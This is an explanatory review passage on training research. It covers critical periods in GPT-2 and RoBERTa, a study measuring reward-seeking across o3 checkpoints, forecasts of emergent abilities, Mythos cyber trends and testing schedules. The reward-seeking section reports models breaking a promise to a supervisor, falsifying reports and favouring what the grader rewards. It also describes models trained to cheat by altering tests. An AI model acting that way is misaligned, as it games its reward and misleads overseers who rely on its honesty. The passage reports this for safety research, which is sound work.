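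The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on less text, with one of ten natural languages or the programming language Java as the first language. Models predicted English slightly better after a related language, but their scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP showed no such pattern. Java helped with English grammar more than most of the natural languages did. So the absence of a critical period does not seem to depend on the choice of German and Finnish.

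A single counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, and these models are a good candidate. They may not count as successful learners, though, because GPT-2 scored about 75% on BLiMP, where people agree with the expected answers 89% of the time. More seriously, the researchers raised the learning rate again when training on the second language began, which is standard practice but may have made the models artificially adaptable. Repeating the experiment without this increase would show how much it matters.

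Unlike most bilingual adults, the late learners had also lost their first language. When training in German or Finnish continued alongside English, a more realistic schedule, GPT-2 learned English less well than when the first language stopped, while RoBERTa learned it better. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that experience does not necessarily cause a critical period, and consider their results only weak evidence that brain maturation causes the human one. Experience could still make children less adaptable even if it does not have that effect on these models.

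### Changing a model's beliefs during training

Researchers can also use copies of a model to study how a tendency changes within a single training run. In reinforcement learning, software called a grader scores the model's answers. A model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

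In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was meant to improve abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, about what different parties wanted.

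In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In another copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = double quotes when the grader prefers them − double quotes when the leadership prefers them

with both terms as percentages. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that its users liked the same thing. In early trials with a single party's preferences, the researchers saw models reason in this way.

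They repeated the procedure with three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. For pairs without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python exercises, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

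Another experiment used documents about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues report how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
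| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading the documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. But when it was told that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise most of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar difference between the two checkpoints.

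Each checkpoint's results are experimental, because the researchers decided what each copy would believe. The comparison between checkpoints is longitudinal, so it shows that the effect of those beliefs grew during the run, but not which part of the training made it grow. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations and found none adequate. Results also changed little in the pairings without the grader, which makes a general increase in obedience to the documents less likely. To show that the grader's rewards caused the growth, researchers would have to copy an early checkpoint and continue its training with different rewards.

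Two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, provide some evidence of this kind. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of both on programming tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Training that rewards cheating can therefore increase reward-seeking in more than one model, though by very different amounts.

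The o3 results support the claim that reward-seeking increased during that run, at least on some of these fairly short tasks. They also show that such an increase is possible in other models. They cannot show how common such increases are, because another run might turn out differently. Nor do they describe the finished o3, which was trained further.

### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning weaker models

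A forecast can succeed even if nobody knows the cause. Doctors can predict a child's adult height from earlier measurements without knowing which genes are responsible. Predicting when a model will first do better than chance on a task is harder, because the earlier scores may all be at chance, leaving no rise to extrapolate.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to forecast how capable a model must be to beat chance at a task. Fine-tuning on more examples lowers this threshold, so the researchers measured how the threshold moves as the number of examples shrinks and estimated where it would be with almost none.

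They described accuracy by

accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is its accuracy before the ability appears and *A* is how steeply accuracy rises afterwards. *E* is the loss at which the rise begins. They then assumed that *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants estimated from the fine-tuned models. Suppose accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 10,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100. The threshold falls by 0.1 each time the number of examples falls to a tenth. With the ten examples that a prompt might contain, it should therefore be about 1.8, even if no model has yet reached a loss that low.

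Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly released model family. They fitted the equations to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored about as well as guessing before fine-tuning. They then compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared.

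They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the compute of the first model that had the ability with that of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast.

| Benchmark | Task | How many times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Judging grammar | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common-sense questions | 1.9 |

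Warning of an ability one fourfold increase in compute ahead is useful but short, since that increase is enough to train a model with twice as many parameters on twice as much text. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. Forecasting an ability's further growth is much easier once the ability has appeared. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's prediction of such growth across a thousandfold increase in compute.

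These were also forecasts of results that already existed. The researchers compared different equations on the same four benchmarks, so the method might do less well on new ones. They made one forecast about a model that did not exist. For this they used the three sizes of Llama 2, which all failed almost every problem in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

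### Later evidence on forecasting

Later studies support the idea behind the method more than the forecasts themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same shift in dozens of models from many developers. However, their results also show that a forecast may fail if the developer adds exam questions to the next model's pretraining text, because the ability will then probably appear earlier than expected from older models.

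Snell and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. Using only the small models, they correctly predicted which version would first beat chance on MMLU. The method can therefore account for new training data if the developer has already trained a small model on it. It cannot predict the effect of a change nobody has tried. They also warn that it may not work for distilled models or models with a different architecture.

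The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a program that predicted benchmark results from records of past experiments. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

Some recent forecasts concern a single training run instead of the next model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses warning signs to predict when an ability will appear. On average, the sign came about 84% of the way to the ability's onset, so the sign for an ability that appears at step 10,000 would come at around step 8,400. The ratio held up in blind tests, although its cause is unknown. According to the study, changing the training method can disrupt the timing, and researchers know of no warning sign for most of the abilities that worry them.

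Controlled retraining could also help measure how often the warning sign is a false alarm. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* recommends building a collection of models that cannot acquire a given ability, for instance because their training lacks the necessary data. If the warning sign appears in these models, it is a false alarm. Developers of the largest models usually have only one run of each, so they cannot easily find out how often false alarms occur.

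*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also made forecasts, fixing the constants in its equation before measuring any of the models used to test it. The tests covered only induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The study cites Lavie and colleagues, who concluded instead that the timing of emergence is inherently unpredictable in the kind of attention most language models use. The success with induction is encouraging, but induction is simple and well understood, unlike planning a cyberattack.

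### What "seven months ahead" means

Forecasts about the most capable commercial models usually rely on trends across releases. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

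The number of months comes from dividing a difference in scores by the slope of the line:

months ahead = (model's score − trend's score on that date) ÷ trend's rise per month

If the trend rises by 2 points a month and a model scores 14 points above it, the model is seven months ahead, meaning it has the score the trend would have reached seven months later. This does not mean that its developer did seven months of work in less time, or that its hacking ability appeared suddenly during training.

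The result also depends on which models set the trend. *Claude Mythos #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Ramez Naam's analysis of general capabilities, in which Mythos was above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the trend for all developers, apparently because earlier Claude models had been behind OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, disputed whether this comparison was meaningful. The choice of a straight line also matters. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government now estimates that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. If progress has sped up, Mythos may be an early point on a steeper trend rather than an exception to the old one.

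Releases are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. Outsiders do not know how much of the difference between the two models came from size, data, training methods or release timing. If a company holds back a finished model for three months, the model appears three months further behind the trend than it would have if released immediately.

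The most informative comparison may be between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version released in April was much stronger. This suggests that a large part of the improvement came late in training. But two checkpoints are too few to show whether the improvement was sudden, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what changed between them.

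Most of the benchmarks measured how well models exploit known weaknesses in software. The evidence on finding new weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious weaknesses were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with Mythos Preview, so more searching could have raised the count even if the model was no better at finding them. Giving an older model the same budget and software would separate the two explanations.

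For safety, what a model can do may matter more than where it falls relative to the trend. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a model can be exactly on trend and still cross a dangerous threshold. The trend is more useful for estimating how soon the next model might cross one.

### How often to test for dangerous abilities

Developers' safety policies set out when they will look for dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time required full testing of a model if its effective compute, which takes account of better methods as well as more computation, had grown fourfold, or if it had had six months of fine-tuning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's rewritten policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal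 ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports. A developer may need to test much more often than it reports.

Forecasting research suggests that a fourfold increase in compute is too long a gap between forecasts. Snell and colleagues could predict about that far ahead on their two best benchmarks, but only about half as far on the others. A developer relying on such forecasts would have to renew them at least every time effective compute doubled. Even that might not be often enough, because dangerous abilities may well be harder to predict than performance on common-sense questions.

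A six-month gap between tests is risky for a different reason: models can improve faster than usual in that time. Suppose a developer last tested a model that was on the trend, and six months later has one that is seven months ahead of the trend. The improvement between the two models would usually take 13 months. Using Epoch AI's confidence interval for Mythos Preview, the figure could be anywhere from 9 to 19 months.

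Changes in training are therefore a better trigger for testing than the calendar alone. A new data mixture or the start of reinforcement learning can alter a model's abilities within weeks, and the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have been a poor guide to the version that Anthropic released. Full tests are expensive, so developers could run short tests at many checkpoints and full ones when the short tests show a marked change. A framework on the website of the evaluation group METR (2025) similarly sets points during development and deployment for both lighter and full evaluations.

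Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the dangerous task and then testing the copy would give extra warning, because the copy may succeed before the original does. If the copy fails too, the developer has better reason to wait until the next test, though the failure doesn't prove that the ability is far away.

Tests of a model's behaviour also need repeating because what the behaviour depends on can change during training. In the o3 run, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had only a slight effect on its honesty at the early checkpoint but a large effect at the late one. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training. A late checkpoint might pass an ordinary honesty test only because it expects honesty to earn a high score, so developers should also test copies that expect honesty to earn a low score.
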